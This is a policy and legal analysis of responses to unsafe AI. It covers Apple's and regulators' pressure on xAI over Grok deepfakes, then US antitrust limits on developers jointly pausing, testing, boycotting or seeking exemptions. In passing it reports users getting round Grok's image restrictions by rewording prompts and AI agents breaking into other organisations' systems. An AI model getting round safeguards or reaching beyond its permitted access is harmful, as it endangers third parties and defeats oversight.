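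Apple lost very little by making the threat because it never had to carry it out. The threat also had a clear condition, and Apple could check for itself whether xAI had met it. But Apple made the threat privately, so other developers couldn't learn from it at the time. The fixes were also imperfect. NBC News reported that people could still get round some of the restrictions by changing their prompts. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects hadn't consented.

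Regulators also moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

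Nine months later, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. But it had obtained changes from xAI, even though gaps in the law prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app. In January, xAI blocked people from using that app to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. A national regulator can evidently get a developer to make changes before issuing a fine, but some of those changes may apply only in the regulator's own country.

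xAI did change, then, and more quickly than Ofcom could finish its investigation. It is hard to say who deserves the credit, because Apple, Ofcom and the senators all applied pressure in the same few weeks. Apple's threat has the best-documented connection to particular changes, since xAI had to keep revising the app until Apple approved it. The company released several more models in 2026, but there is no good evidence that the sanctions made it race any faster.

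The EU also responded with a new law, which bans AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent from 2 December 2026. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok* reports that the Commission told Google, Apple and Meta to check whether such apps were available through their services. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* explains that these were formal requests for information, which don't imply that any of the companies broke the law. App stores in the EU will find it harder to treat removing such apps as optional.

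Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. X was already supposed to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. The Commission's investigation was still open in December, and the US administration was pressing Europe to enforce its platform rules less strictly. X seems to respond when the Commission finishes a case. After the EU fined it €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, X proposed remedies that the Commission accepted the following July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

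## Checking a joint response against United States antitrust law

When Apple told xAI to fix Grok or risk its removal from the App Store, it was acting alone to enforce its own rules. If Apple and Google had agreed to remove Grok together, they would have had to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act. An AI developer faces the same question whenever it wants rivals to join it in responding to another developer's unsafe system.

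A lawyer would ask three questions in order. Have the developers made an agreement? If so, would courts condemn it under the per se rule, without hearing the justification? If not, does it pass the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms? Courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason, as Felstead notes, but a joint pause is among the agreements least likely to be judged under it.

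### Whether the developers have agreed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it doesn't apply if a developer delays a model because its own staff think it is unsafe, even if customers end up with less choice. But an understanding between developers counts as an agreement, even without a contract or a meeting.

Copying a rival isn't an agreement by itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers complained that regional phone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ruled against the customers because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory, and the complaint contained too few facts to suggest an agreement. Similarly, B can see that A has delayed its model, decide that it now has less to lose by waiting, and delay its own.

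The risk grows if A invites B to join in. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, named all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had talked to each other, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had agreed. Each knew that the others had received the same request, and each could have lost business by complying alone.

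Courts look closely at conduct that makes little sense for a company acting alone. Holding back in an assurance game fits that description, because a developer gains from it only if the others hold back too. A plaintiff can therefore ask why the developer held back unless it knew that the others would. The developer's best answer is a reason that would have applied whatever the others did. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such a reason in the summer of 2026, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

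Companies can also reach an agreement through a third party. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two appeals over software that recommended room prices to casino hotels. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a case against hotels in Atlantic City. According to the complaint, the hotels gave the software confidential data, knew their competitors were doing the same, and largely followed its recommendations. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas, though the allegations and arguments differed somewhat. Developers that give confidential data to a shared auditor and follow its instructions could face a similar accusation.

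### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule when competitors fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Felstead gives examples of how developers with good intentions could break this rule. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research. In a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, so developers could also break the law by agreeing to a pause, even if the pause never starts.

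In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a restriction by the NCAA, which organises college sport, on how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court said that it would ordinarily condemn such a limit on output per se. It applied the rule of reason instead because colleges can't play football without agreeing on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because its television plan raised prices and reduced the number of games on sale.

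Developers that wanted to pause together would need a similar exception. They could argue that safe AI, like college football, requires competitors to agree on some rules, but the comparison is weak because each developer can build and sell a model without the others' help. They might do better to argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them without examining their effects.

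A limit is also easier to defend if it supports a wider project. Suppose A and B build a tool for detecting misuse and agree that neither will sell it until they have finished testing it. The delay helps them make a product that neither might have made alone. A promise to stop training their separate models doesn't help them make a joint product. The law firm Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between agreeing to slow the development of capabilities and investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

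Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could have raised antitrust problems. OpenAI could have stopped competing unilaterally, but the rival would presumably have had to accept its help. Felstead argues that the two companies might then have made an agreement to limit output.

### Refusing to deal with E

A company can generally choose its customers and suppliers, at least if it isn't a monopolist. Competitors acting together have less freedom, because an agreement to shut somebody out can be an illegal group boycott.

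Good intentions may not protect the group from liability. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve legal defence, and the Supreme Court was willing to assume that their cause was worthwhile. It still held the boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers were competitors who had withheld their services to get a higher price. If A, B, C and D refused to deal with E, they would have a different aim, but they might still win customers from E.

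Courts don't condemn every boycott per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the per se rule wouldn't apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't change this.

A's antitrust risk therefore depends largely on what E would lose. If the other four developers all stopped selling their coding models to E, it might lose about 8% of its engineering speed, as in the earlier example, but could carry on with its own model, so the others' models would be hard to call essential. But E could easily argue that four of the five frontier developers together have market power. If they also persuaded cloud companies or chip makers to drop E, the boycott would look much more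 like those that courts condemn per se. Expelling E from a joint safety group is less risky, unless the group controls something such as a certificate that customers insist on.

A group that refuses a product it calls unsafe can face an antitrust suit, as in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It refused the seal to a heater made by Radiant Burners, a small company that said its heater was at least as safe as approved ones. Radiant claimed that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for its heaters. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it because a joint refusal of this kind could be illegal per se.

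The Court was judging only the complaint, so it didn't find that the heater was safe or that anybody had rigged the tests. A court today might also look more closely at the group's market power, because *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* came 24 years later. Even so, A and its allies should be careful about combining a test with a refusal. They can publish the finding that E's model helps people break into hospital computers and let each cloud company decide for itself. If they get the cloud companies to agree to refuse any model without the group's seal, E can make much the same complaint as Radiant did.

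### What safety can justify

If the per se rule doesn't apply, courts usually apply the rule of reason in three stages. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. When the harm is obvious, a court may take a "quick look" and go almost straight to the defendants' justification.

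Developers may not be able to defend their agreement by arguing that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry that thought competition was too dangerous had to take its argument to Congress.

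Supporters of a joint pause say that competition pushes developers to release unsafe models, which is nearly the same argument the engineers made in *Professional Engineers*. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who weren't party to any sale. The harm to outsiders doesn't help much to distinguish AI, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the harm is a better distinction, but a court that accepted it would have to decide how dangerous AI is, and that decision lets courts avoid this kind of question.

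Developers have a better chance of defending their agreement if they can show that it helps customers choose. Askell and colleagues observed that buyers can't judge the safety of a complex neural network. If A, B, C and D publish results from the same test, a hospital can compare their models, and each developer has a reason to improve its score. A court can count this in the agreement's favor because it benefits competition. The same argument is weak for a pause, because a pause leaves the hospital with fewer new models to choose from.

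The developers would also have to write the test fairly. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the National Electrical Code, a set of safety standards that a private association publishes and many governments adopt as law. The association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in walls. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. They won 394 to 390.

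The steel companies said they were entitled to do this because antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. The Supreme Court disagreed because the companies were trying to influence a private association whose members had money at stake. It accepted that private safety standards can be good for competition when fair procedures keep biased members from controlling the result.

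So A, B, C and D can ask Congress to restrain E, even if they would profit from it, but they have less protection if they set the rules themselves. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, makes this criticism of existing safety cooperation. A developer that helps set a threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes. The danger is greatest if the developers choose the threshold after seeing everyone's scores. They could reduce it by inviting E to take part, publishing their technical reasons, and giving the deciding votes to people who don't work for any developer. The companies that signed the White House Accord would be wise to do the same when they meet to set standards.

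### Seven responses compared

No court has yet ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers, so the table can only predict how one might treat them:

| Response to E | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment | What affects the risk most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back its own model | No | Section 1 doesn't apply | Whether A asked its rivals for assurances first |
| Several developers hold back after public statements | Disputed | Lawful if each decided alone; otherwise much like a formal pause | Whether the statements invited and accepted a joint plan |
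| Sharing data about vulnerabilities | Yes | Rule of reason, with a fairly low risk | Whether they also share prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common safety tests | Yes | Rule of reason | Who writes the tests, and whether each developer decides what to do with the results |
| A shared auditor that triggers pauses | Probably, through the auditor | Uncertain; possibly per se | The auditor's independence and how much it leaves to judgement |
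| A formal pause | Yes | High risk of per se condemnation | Whether a law requires the pause |
| Joint refusal to deal with E | Yes | Per se or rule of reason | Their market power, and whether E needs what they withhold |

Small changes can move a response from one row to another. Suppose A finds a jailbreak that works on all five developers' models. If it sends B the details, B can protect its customers without learning anything about A's plans. If A adds that it will delay its next model until March to fix the problem, B learns when it will face new competition. If A then asks whether B will also wait until March, the two are discussing a pause.

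Common tests can change in the same way. If B's model fails, B may still decide to release it with better monitoring. But if the developers have agreed that nobody may release a model that fails, they have turned the test into an output limit that could delay any of their products. Such an agreement would make the test more useful for safety but harder to defend.

A shared auditor is the hardest case. Even if A, B, C and D never discuss a pause, each knows that the others have signed the same contract with the auditor. Felstead thinks these contracts could work like a joint output limit, although an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for applying the rule of reason.

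### Why a believable promise is also good evidence

The model pause agreement described earlier would give a plaintiff most of the evidence it needed. The trigger and the duty show what the developers agreed to do. The weekly inspections show that each expected the others to do it, and the adjudicator's records show whether they did. If the agreement also penalises a developer that carries on training, it would be clear that the five developers had not decided separately. Felstead calls this the real difficulty with a pause, because the features that make it work also prove that the companies have agreed to it.

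The developers can't solve this by being vague or secretive. A vague pause is harder to prove in court, but it leaves A with little reason to believe that B has stopped. If they keep the pause secret, customers and governments can't help enforce it, and the documents will look much worse if a court sees them.

A written contract to pause might not be enforceable. If B broke it, A would have to ask a court to make B pay for continuing with its own product. A court won't enforce a promise to do what antitrust law forbids, so B could avoid paying by arguing that the whole agreement was illegal. The legal risk therefore makes the promise less believable as well as more expensive.

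A can avoid some of this by making promises to people other than its rivals. For example, it could announce that it will always wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, as Anthropic has done, and let an embedded evaluator publish whether it waits. B could then see that A keeps its word without promising anything in return. But A would have to keep waiting even if B didn't. If A instead announced that it would wait only if B did, that would be an offer to B, and B's acceptance could complete an agreement.

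### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing AI, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They make one claim under Section 1, that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, and they want damages and an injunction (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

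The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026)). They also accept that AI development needs to slow for safety. They call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Their central argument, which closely follows *Professional Engineers*, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

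Their evidence is unusual because it consists almost entirely of what executives said in public, as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains. The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The main events the plaintiffs rely on are:

- In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Representatives of the companies have allegedly met regularly since then.
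- On 12 September, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, with Musk writing that "Dario is right".
- On 14 September, Altman said that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption.
- On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

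The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances, much like the letter and the distributors' response in *Interstate Circuit*. They also cite his statement that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to Stan, they argue that this statement shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

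The companies could give a more innocent explanation of the same words. A careful company might ask for a waiver because it hasn't agreed to anything yet. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", and a company can provide confidence in its safety without slowing down. His only definite promise on 12 September was to bring in independent evaluators, which doesn't limit any company's output.

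The companies could also point out that nobody specified a maximum pace of development, and that Google and OpenAI kept releasing new models that autumn. The plaintiffs can reply that an informal understanding is enough, and that the companies might have released even more without one. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain records of what the companies' representatives discussed.

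Proving harm may be harder than proving an agreement. A subscriber who still pays the same price has to show that the product should have been better. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that this difference hasn't yet appeared in the products, because development takes months, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives (Levine).

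Google recently defeated a similar claim from consumers who argued that its deals to be the default search engine held back innovation. US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available (Legal 500). The AI subscribers may have more evidence, because OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed the training of its next generation. But both companies gave their own safety reasons, so the subscribers would have to show that an agreement caused these decisions.

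In the first reported dispute in the case, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which would move the claims against it from court to a private decision-maker. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision is procedural and doesn't mean that the companies made an illegal agreement. The court had scheduled an initial case conference for 23 December.

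SpaceXAI had also failed to force arbitration in another case, about automatic renewals of its SuperGrok subscription. On 22 October, a judge of the same court found that the sign-up page hadn't shown a customer the terms clearly enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The customer had opened his account in March 2025, so the ruling may not apply to people who signed up in other ways.

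### Who can sue, and for how much

A private plaintiff who wins a US antitrust case can recover treble damages, meaning three times the loss, plus legal fees. The jury in *Allied Tube* put the plastic-conduit maker's lost profits at $3.8 million, so treble damages came to $11.4 million.

The amounts could be much larger for AI subscriptions. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. Each person has lost $12, for a total of $120 million, and tripling that gives damages of $360 million.

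Each company that joined the agreement is liable for the full damages, and one that pays more than its share can't make the others contribute. If damages total $360 million and three of four defendants settle for $20 million each, the last could owe the remaining $300 million. This gives every company a reason to settle early, even if it thinks it would win. The shared liability may also make a company reluctant to join a pause with others whose executives write careless messages.

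The federal government can sue too, through the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. If convicted, a company can be fined up to $100 million, and sometimes more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. The department normally reserves these charges for clear per se violations such as price fixing. An openly announced safety pause would be an unusual target, but lawyers can't promise their clients that it wouldn't be prosecuted.

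State attorneys general can sue without federal approval, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. According to Legal 500, the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, but a group of states sued, and 12 attorneys general reached a settlement in September 2026. California has also passed a law against monopolization that takes effect in 2027, so a dominant developer there may need to consider state law even when it acts alone.

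Developers could therefore be sued over a joint pause even if the White House supported it. Private plaintiffs and states generally have four years to claim damages, and in that time a new administration could take office and the developers could fall out with each other.

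## Getting legal permission to act together

A developer that wants to act with its rivals needs protection from everyone who could sue it, and no single agency can provide that.

Suppose A wants B, C and D to exchange details of jailbreaks, run a common safety test, and pause together if any model fails it. Exchanging jailbreaks and running tests are probably legal already, so A mainly needs reassurance about them. A pause may well be illegal, so A needs something that changes its legal position. Few of the routes in this table can do that:

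| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Whom it binds | How long it takes | Can private plaintiffs still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | In theory | Only the agency that issues it, and loosely | Often months | Yes |
| Agency guidelines | They could explain when a pause deserves a full hearing | Neither courts nor states | The agencies began work on new ones in February 2026 | Yes |
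| 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | No | Neither courts nor states | Available now | Yes |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Federal and state courts | The parties file a notice within 90 days of their agreement | Yes, but usually only for actual damages |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Federal and state courts | About three months in the 2020 pandemic | Yes, but the companies have a defence |
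| Joint petitioning | Only the request for one | Courts | No wait | Yes, but they should lose if the lobbying is genuine |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, if Congress includes it | Depends on the wording | Requires a new law | Depends on the wording |
| Law that requires the pause | Yes | Every developer it covers, including E | Requires a new law | They should lose if the developers only obeyed it |

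### Asking an agency about a specific plan

To get a business review letter, A and B describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The procedure covers only future conduct, so they can't use it to clear a pause that has already begun. The department can change its mind later, but it says it has never brought a criminal case after approving the plan of a company that had disclosed everything.

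The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. The Commission can withdraw one, but it won't act against a company that relied on it in good faith and stops promptly when told to. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, neither agency can prevent a private lawsuit, although courts may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

These procedures often take months, which Just Security considers too slow when companies urgently need to work together. If A finds a jailbreak on Monday that works on B's model, B needs the details that day. A could avoid the delay by asking in advance for approval of a standing procedure. The agencies can also work faster. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

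### Guidance that applies to everyone

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines for collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would ordinarily leave alone. One covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Two of the five frontier developers could have used it, because three others would have remained, but a group of three could not. The zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so they wouldn't have protected a naked agreement to pause.

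The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawal. He later said the decision was "made entirely out of spite and resentment", according to aicentral.

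In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation among AI developers. The think tank ICLE proposed a safe harbour for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%. This might help small developers, but if the five frontier developers had equal shares, any two would have 40% and exceed the limit.

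Comments closed in May, and the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November.

The agencies already took a narrower approach in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, where they wrote that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A could use the same approach to send B a jailbreak and a filter that blocks it. The statement helps much less if A also wants to discuss when either company will release its next model.

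The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Unlike the 2014 statement, it binds courts, but it doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. Felstead thinks the Act might already cover some AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

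The 2015 Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. The Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. If the Act expires, developers can still cite the 2014 statement, but they will lose the exemption.

### Registering a joint research project

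If A and B develop a common test, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires a court to judge the project under the rule of reason. If they also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. If the Act had covered the illegal slowdown in the earlier example, the developers would have owed $120 million instead of $360 million.

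The Act doesn't cover a slowdown, though, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, reviewable and time-limited. A one-month pause to fix a documented flaw might then qualify, while an open-ended promise to improve models more slowly probably wouldn't.

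Later amendments also protect organisations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. A could therefore help write an AI safety standard through a protected organisation and still face treble damages for what it did there.

### An agreement sponsored by the president

The Defense Production Act lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements when conditions may threaten national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

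Companies that follow the agreement's terms can use it as a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under state law. A plaintiff can still sue, but the defence gives much stronger protection than a letter from an agency.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It held a public meeting about the agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. But that agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals. To justify a pause, the government would have to argue that the country is safer if companies supply less for a while. It could make that argument about a model that breaks into power stations, but E could still refuse to join because the agreement would be voluntary.

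### Asking for a law together

Competitors can lobby together without permission. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies ran a publicity campaign to get laws and enforcement that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to their attempt to influence government, even though they wanted to harm competitors. A, B, C and D can therefore draft a bill that would force E to add safeguards, and campaign for it together. They lose this protection if the lobbying is a sham, as when companies file baseless objections only to delay a competitor.

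They also can't start the pause while Congress considers the bill. The Washington lawyers who boycotted new cases were also trying to influence a government, but the Supreme Court condemned their boycott because the lawyers themselves had restrained trade. If the four developers withheld their models until Congress acted against E, they could face the same objection.

### An exemption from Congress

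Congress could protect information sharing between AI companies without protecting a joint pause. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Banks argued that companies could already share information about cyber threats but had no comparable framework for AI-specific risks (Capitol Releases' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026)).

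*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, adds that companies could "coordinate their responses" to security threats. This could be a modest addition that lets companies block the same group of hackers, or a much bigger one that lets them delay their models together. The bill's supporters talk mainly about theft and espionage, which suggests the modest reading.

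The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It has also become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The bill may therefore depend on the same stalled legislation as the extension of the 2015 cybersecurity law.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Only Congress can fully grant one, because an agency can decide not to sue but can't take away the right of a subscriber or a state to do so.

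### A law that requires the pause

If Congress ordered developers to stop work whenever a model reached a specified level of danger, they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey. As Felstead points out, complying with a legal duty isn't a conspiracy among competitors. Such a law could also bind E, which no voluntary agreement can do. But it would protect developers only for doing what it required. If it required a 30-day pause and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 60, they could still be sued over the extra 30 days.

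The federal government has so far avoided mandatory limits. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order letting developers give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. A can choose to take part, but if A and B agree to wait the full 30 days, A can't claim that the order required them to.

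Congress is considering stronger rules in the Frontier Act, which would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Act would also let the government suspend a dangerous model, so it could stop E directly and the others might not need a joint pause. But Representative Lori Trahan was revising the bill in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

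Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Many of them want to oversee AI companies more closely, but a majority may not support a mandatory pause. Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked for a narrower power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

A state could also require a pause. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that supported raisin prices by limiting how much growers could sell. The Sherman Act didn't prohibit this because the state itself had imposed the limit. Under later cases, a state must clearly adopt such a policy and actively supervise any companies that help carry it out, so California couldn't pass a law allowing A and B to pause whenever they liked.

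Congress could close this route by overriding state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Trahan's revision of the Frontier Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

When Amodei proposed pacing in September, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, such as "mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). He also thought the most effective way to pace development was "via regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). An exemption would therefore help companies willing to cooperate, but he didn't regard it as a substitute for rules that bind the others.

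Mediation protects developers much less than an exemption does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure for getting approval and they hadn't used it. Developers that discuss a pause in front of a friendly official, without getting formal approval, could also find that they have no immunity.

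Felstead supports narrow legal protection because cautious lawyers may advise against even a joint test that would probably survive a lawsuit. But he doesn't want a general exemption, and he accepts that companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

Ferguson was much less sympathetic. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want to keep challengers out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that audits could have this effect because they are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a startup. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries about an exemption, according to PYMNTS's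 *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security, so nobody needs an exemption for it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse and favour suitably structured safety talks instead.

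Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in September, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and he pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. A company could use such a meeting to find out what the department would approve, but it would still need a formal letter before it could rely on the answer.

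OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. This seems to contradict Amodei, but Lehane was apparently talking about safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow or halt development. Both could be right if the three companies were exchanging test results and Amodei wanted them to agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI.

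### What the experts disagree about

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber represents businesses and doesn't name the experts or give exact numbers, so the experts' arguments are more useful than the tally of their answers.

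Several experts thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, ideally with quick business review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred to regulate AI in advance because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an antitrust exemption, because explicit coordination might otherwise gradually weaken competition.

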